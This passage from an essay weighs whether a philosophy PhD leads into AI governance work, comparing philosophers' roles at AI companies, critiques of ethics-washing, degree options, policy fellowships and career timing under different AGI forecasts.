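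| Responsible AI programmes at companies | Ken Archer (Microsoft), Michael Brent (Boston Consulting Group) | 2 |
| Forecasting and strategy | Katja Grace (AI Impacts), Daniel Kokotajlo, William MacAskill (Forethought) | 3 |
| Alignment, model character or ethics | Amanda Askell and Harvey Lederman (Anthropic), Leif Hancox-Li (Vijil) | 3 |
| AI consciousness and welfare | Robert Long and Patrick Butlin (Eleos AI), Geoff Keeling (Google) | 3 |
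| Role not given | Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion (Anthropic); Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas (Google DeepMind); Johnny Soraker (Google) | 9 |

Only four people in the table have jobs that are plainly in AI governance. The total is nine if we include those who run responsible AI programmes, which set a company's internal rules for AI, and those who research forecasting and strategy. Six work on alignment, model character, ethics, consciousness or welfare. Anthropic and Google employ half of the people in the table, and the post and comments don't identify any of these twelve as working on governance. Some of the nine people whose roles aren't given may work on governance, but Gabriel and Carlsmith, for example, are best known for their writing on ethics and alignment.

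The two fields sometimes overlap. Sutherland said that philosophers write both the constitutions for AI models and Google's AI Principles. A company's principles about what it will build are internal rules, so writing them is governance. A constitution mostly concerns how a model should behave. For example, Claude's constitution discusses a rule requiring the model to give every distressed user the same list of support services. The University of Dundee, where Askell once studied philosophy, explains the objection that the services may be useless to a particular user and that the model may learn to follow procedures instead of paying attention to people. This is interesting work for a philosopher, but it differs from drafting a law or advising a regulator.

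Part-time work for AI companies is even further from governance. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who commented on the list, gives a company's model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its answer, and writes up how well it reasoned. The work doesn't require programming, which he says is completely beyond him.

Some critics think that companies hire philosophers for show. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes a fear of "ethics-washing", in which a company uses its philosophers to look committed to safety and to suggest that its models are advanced enough to need serious people's attention. Even philosophers free to work as they choose would ultimately answer to investors. Netopia's *Philosophy Alibi* (2026) is harsher, and imagines companies dismissing worries about mass surveillance and killer robots by saying they have hired philosophers. H. Mustafa Akyol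 makes a subtler argument in an essay introduced in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026). He thinks institutional pressure can turn critical thinkers into people who apply established frameworks without asking whether they are legitimate. If he is right, a company's philosophers could work hard and sincerely and still fail to question those frameworks, as philosophers should.

In public, the companies mostly talk about how many philosophers they consult or hire. Moneywise reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" about the rules for ChatGPT. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked with Askell at OpenAI, said that his company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). These remarks don't answer the critics,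 because a company could consult hundreds of philosophers and ignore them all.

Sutherland's reporting is better evidence against the charge. He found that the philosophers seem to hold fairly senior positions and do shape how companies develop their models. Askell's constitution is hard to dismiss as decoration, but it shows that she influences how Claude behaves, not that she has a say in which products Anthropic sells, who it sells them to, or which laws it supports. Someone who wants to affect those decisions should check whether a job involves them before taking it.

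### The missing count of failures

In July 2026 the New York Times published a feature on philosophers who work on AI, including Askell, Long, Gabriel, Butlin and Keeling, according to Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026). One reader joked that the newspaper had asked "a few PhDs from NYU and Oxford" whether they were underemployed. The careers above are also skewed towards philosophers from famous departments who did well, because people tend to hear about them. Askell and Long both studied at New York University, which has one of the best records of placing its graduates in academic jobs.

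Nobody seems to have counted the philosophers who tried to enter AI governance and failed. Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* is about how AI is changing the academic market. Without a count of failures, a list of successes is consistent with almost any success rate. Suppose the nine people in the first three rows of the table were the only philosophers who had ever made the move. The success rate would be 50% if 18 had tried and 2% if 450 had.

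It is also hard to tell what got these philosophers into AI governance. Cibralic and Boudreaux both had policy experience before RAND, which probably helped. But if most of the philosophers RAND turned down had it too, something else must have decided who got in. The same uncertainty applies to Long's reading group and Askell's links to effective altruism.

The older stories may also be out of date. Askell and Long found their jobs before ChatGPT came out and drew many more people to the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, which employed both Beckstead and Long, closed in 2024.

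A better study would follow everyone who graduated from a set of philosophy programmes, record who looked for governance work, and compare those who found it with those who didn't. The organisers of fellowships that place people in policy jobs could provide a quicker check by publishing the acceptance rate for philosophers, since they know which degrees their applicants have and whom they accepted.

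## How does it compare with law, economics, political science and technical degrees?

80,000 Hours' advice on which degree to take into AI governance has changed a good deal, but no version of it recommends philosophy. Around the end of 2021, its first choice was machine learning, for anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school. Failing that, it suggested law at Yale or Harvard, then international relations for people who wanted to do research or strategic studies for those who wanted to put policy into practice. It also listed economics, public policy and political science as useful fields. It left out philosophy even though it said in the same place that the field needed disentanglement research, and Carrick Flynn had held up a philosopher as the model for that work.

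*Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019), as revised in July 2023, ranked machine learning degrees alongside law and policy degrees instead of above them, and ranked economics lower. It placed a policy job at a leading AI company or a fellowship inside government ahead of any degree. Credentials still mattered, because Washington is so large that people there often have to judge strangers quickly. One person told 80,000 Hours that when officials learn a colleague went to Yale Law School, they sometimes joke awkwardly that the colleague will probably be their boss one day. A philosophy PhD probably carries less prestige among them.

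As of 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer ranks subjects. Its page on policy research says the work doesn't require one specific background. Its page on government work, which dates from before the November midterms, is less encouraging for philosophers. It calls policy master's degrees "particularly useful in DC", along with law degrees and "PhDs in relevant fields", but doesn't specify which fields are relevant. A philosopher who wrote a dissertation on liability for AI accidents could argue that their PhD qualifies, but unlike a lawyer, they would have to make that argument to each employer.

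### What each degree offers

The table compares the philosophy PhD with its main alternatives in the United States. Most of the degree lengths come from *US Policy Master's Degrees*, an undated EA Forum guide by people who had worked in Washington policy for several years.

| Degree | Years | What it trains | Governance work it opens | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy PhD | 5–7 | Analysing concepts and arguments, long-form writing | Policy research, some company jobs | University teaching, in a crowded market |
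| Law degree | 3 | Reading and drafting legal texts, regulation, liability | Congress, agencies, legal advocacy, company compliance | Well-paid legal practice |
| Economics PhD | 5–6 | Statistics, modelling incentives, weighing costs and benefits | Research on markets and regulation, analysis for agencies | Universities, central banks, companies |
| Political science or international relations PhD | 5–6 | How governments behave, research methods | Think tanks, work on international coordination | Universities, data science |
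| Technical degree | 2 for a master's, 5–6 for a PhD | How AI systems work, programming, experiments | Testing models, compute governance, science agencies | Engineering and AI research |
| Policy master's | 1–2 | Memo writing, how government works | Agencies, think tanks, Congress | Other policy fields, nonprofits, companies |

The policy master's is the usual choice for a policy career because it is short and practical. Students practise writing memos, which differ a lot from academic papers, and learn the vocabulary and procedures of Washington. At the policy schools in the city, most teachers also have policy jobs, and many programmes hold evening classes so that students can work during the day. The top schools typically accept 15% to 50% of applicants, whereas 80,000 Hours put the chance of admission to a leading philosophy programme at 7%. The drawback is that tuition at the top schools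 runs from about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid, while a PhD often comes with funding.

A law degree suits people who want to be government lawyers or want a lucrative profession to fall back on. It is especially useful in Congress, because small choices of wording affect how an agency will carry out a law. Philosophers care about exact wording too, but they haven't learned how an agency or a judge will read it. A law degree is less useful for research. An EA Forum summary of a series of talks by American policy professionals advises people set on think-tank work not to start one.

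A technical degree teaches knowledge that many lawmakers lack. According to one anecdote on the EA Forum, an influential policymaker didn't know that adapting an existing AI model takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Learning this apparently persuaded them to support restrictions on releasing some models openly. Technical graduates can also build tests for dangerous abilities or design ways to monitor chips, which few philosophers could do. But *US Policy Master's Degrees* doesn't generally recommend a science or engineering degree as a way into policy, because it takes a lot of time and isn't designed for that career. The exceptions are agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, where many senior staff have science PhDs.

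Economists can estimate what a rule would cost and how companies would respond to it, which agencies need to know before they regulate. These estimates are more obviously useful to an official than conceptual analysis, but an economics PhD takes about as long as a philosophy PhD.

A PhD in political science or international relations has many of the same weaknesses as one in philosophy. Allen and Potter (2017), in *Thinking About a Policy-Oriented PhD in International Relations?*, argued that such a degree "is not for most people interested in pure scholarship or policymaking". They wrote in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about foreign policy and defence, that doctoral students work alone, mainly to publish, and don't learn to manage a budget or navigate a bureaucracy. *A bigger question in the alt-ac debate*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, adds that hands-on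 experience often counts for more than academic expertise in foreign policy. Much of the case against a philosophy PhD therefore applies to any PhD. But political scientists have two advantages over philosophers, since they study the institutions that make policy and many of them learn to work with data. The American Political Science Association's advice on jobs outside universities mentions both think-tank fellowships and data science (APSA, 2024).

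How much a doctorate of any kind helps depends on the employer. In one survey of congressional staff in Washington, 23% had a master's degree, 13% a law degree and only 2% a PhD. On the main federal pay scale, which has 15 grades, a bachelor's degree qualifies someone for grade 5, a master's or law degree for grade 9, and a PhD for grade 11. Work experience can often substitute for the degree.

Think tanks, especially older ones, value doctorates more. *US Policy Master's Degrees* quotes figures from Daniel Drezner's book *The Ideas Industry* (2017) showing that 53% of scholars at a group of think tanks founded before 1960 had PhDs, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at younger ones. RAND, where Beba Cibralic and Benjamin Boudreaux work, dates from the 1940s. Many organisations that specialise in AI are less than ten years old, so a PhD will count for less there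 if they follow the same pattern.

### Which fellowships accept philosophers?

Fellowships that place people in policy jobs are one of the best ways into government, and they could make up for a philosopher's lack of contacts. The Horizon Fellowship, which looks the most promising, pays people to work on AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for one to two years. Applications for its 2027 group closed on 30 August 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes it as a programme for experts in emerging technologies, and encourages current students and recent graduates to apply. According to Opportunity Desk (2026), a listings site, Horizon cares more about attitude, abilities and knowledge than about formal credentials, and welcomes people from diverse and interdisciplinary backgrounds.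 So philosophers can reasonably apply, but a philosopher of AI probably has a much better chance than a specialist in ancient ethics.

A doctorate might also help someone start above the lowest of Horizon's three levels. Opportunity Desk lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. But a programme that puts less weight on credentials may value several years of relevant work as much as a doctorate.

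The Presidential Management Fellowship used to be another option for recent graduates with advanced degrees, so a philosophy PhD should have qualified. 80,000 Hours still lists it, but it no longer takes new fellows. The White House ordered its termination in February 2025, according to OPM, the federal personnel office that ran it.

Other fellowships on 80,000 Hours' list are a worse fit for philosophers. In 2023, 80,000 Hours described the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowship as for people with science PhDs or engineering master's degrees, and TechCongress as for mid-career technology professionals. Most philosophers fit neither description. The Science and Technology Policy Institute's fellowship is open to recent college graduates, so it doesn't require a doctorate. At least one programme on the list has ended, so a philosopher should check that a fellowship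 still exists and accepts their field before planning a degree around it.

### A PhD or a master's, starting in 2027

The EA Forum summary of talks by policy professionals, now more than two years old, says that an American PhD usually takes too many years and that a shorter degree followed by several years of policy work is often better for a career in US policy. It makes exceptions for people who have already started a PhD, study in Britain, or want jobs at agencies where a doctorate helps a lot.

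Suppose two people with bachelor's degrees in philosophy start graduate school in autumn 2027. One starts a philosophy PhD in the United States and takes six years, which is about average. The other takes a two-year policy master's in Washington, interns at a federal agency in summer 2028, and starts a policy job in summer 2029. When the PhD student finishes in summer 2033, the other has four years' experience in policy.

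The financial difference is smaller than the lost salary alone. Four years on $78,000, the salary of a junior Horizon fellow, comes to $312,000 before tax, but tuition for the master's could be as much as $132,000. The doctoral student pays no tuition if the programme is fully funded, and probably receives a stipend for most of the six years. The doctoral student mainly loses four years of policy work, with the contacts and institutional knowledge that come with it.

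Leaving a PhD early is also riskier than leaving a policy job early. *To do a PhD or not to do a PhD*, another EA Forum post, points out that much of a PhD's value to employers comes only with finishing it. A student who drops out after three years may leave with a master's in philosophy, while someone who leaves a policy job after one year still has a year of policy experience.

These dates matter more if AI is about to change the world quickly. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. His interviewer, Qureshi (2026), summarises them as ranging from artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. AGI means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. The important step towards AGI is AI that can do AI research by itself, because it could then speed up its own improvement. The table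 shows where the two graduates would be in each scenario.

| Todd's scenario | The philosophy PhD student | The policy master's student |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030 | Still a student | A student, or at most 18 months into a first job |
| Bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s | Probably writing a dissertation | A few years into a policy career |
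| Progress stalls, possibly for several decades | Qualified from 2033 | Working from 2029 |

In the fastest scenario, neither degree is much use. Todd mentioned that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. Both people would be only in their second year by then. Someone sure of this forecast should probably skip graduate school and look for a job or a short fellowship now. One EA Forum writer argued in 2026 that a six-year PhD makes sense in normal times but seems "insane" if the next one to four years are critical. The writer had seen many people go from knowing very little about a narrow policy topic to being a top expert on it in about 12 months.

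Todd wouldn't bet everything on the fastest scenario, because most young people couldn't do much in it. Someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, so it can be better to prepare for a somewhat later date, even at the risk of being too late. But fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so early work may be worth more. Weighing both, Todd suggests planning for a scenario a little longer than the shortest. Established people have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the next few years.

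Todd's example is someone who spends ten years in government, and six years of studying philosophy wouldn't bring the same influence, so the example doesn't support choosing a long degree. In the middle scenario, which he thinks many young people should prepare for, the master's graduate has a network and a record of work when the important decisions come up, while the philosopher is still looking for a first policy job. The master's is the best option in that scenario and at most slightly worse than the alternatives in the other two.

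If progress stalls for decades, four extra years of study matter much less, and the choice depends mostly on which work a person is good at. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, an EA Forum post, argues that personal fit should weigh more than AI forecasts in any case, because the forecasts are so uncertain. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that plans should allow for a wide range of dates. That is a good reason not to base a career choice on a single forecast. A two-year degree is still safer than a six-year one, though, because it leaves more chances to change course.

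The exceptions in the EA Forum advice look reasonable when put into dates. A student who has done four years of an American PhD could finish in 2029 if the degree takes six, the same year as someone who starts a policy master's in 2027. A British PhD takes three to four years, so a student who already has a master's could start in 2027 and finish in 2030 or 2031. Someone with only a bachelor's degree would usually need a one-year master's first, which moves the finish to 2031 or 2032 and removes much of the advantage.

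### Philosophy first, then a different doctorate

Some people study philosophy as undergraduates and take their doctorate in another subject. Ben Garfinkel is executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. According to GovAI's page *Ben Garfinkel*, he studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then completed a doctorate in international relations at Oxford with a thesis on whether economic growth makes countries more secure. He has since researched the security implications of AI and the causes of war. He graduated from Yale in 2016 and was GovAI's acting director by the end of 2021, a shorter period than the average American philosophy PhD takes.

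Jess Whittlestone studied mathematics and philosophy. Todd says Whittlestone would have liked to continue as a philosopher but couldn't see how to have much impact that way. She took a PhD in behavioural science and worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team. She moved into AI policy in 2018, held research posts at Cambridge, and by 2023 was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to TIME, which named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. She spent much of her time there advising British officials on technical details.

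Both had studied mathematics as well as philosophy, and their doctorates were in subjects with an obvious connection to policy. Officials can easily see why they might consult an expert on international security or human decision-making about AI. Both may also have gained much of the benefit of philosophy as undergraduates, since the best evidence that it improves reasoning is about undergraduates. We can't tell from two successful careers how often this route works, and Whittlestone's policy job may have helped her more than her PhD did. But for someone with a philosophy degree who is determined to do a doctorate, a more applied subject could lead to the same research jobs and also give them expertise that governments specifically ask for.
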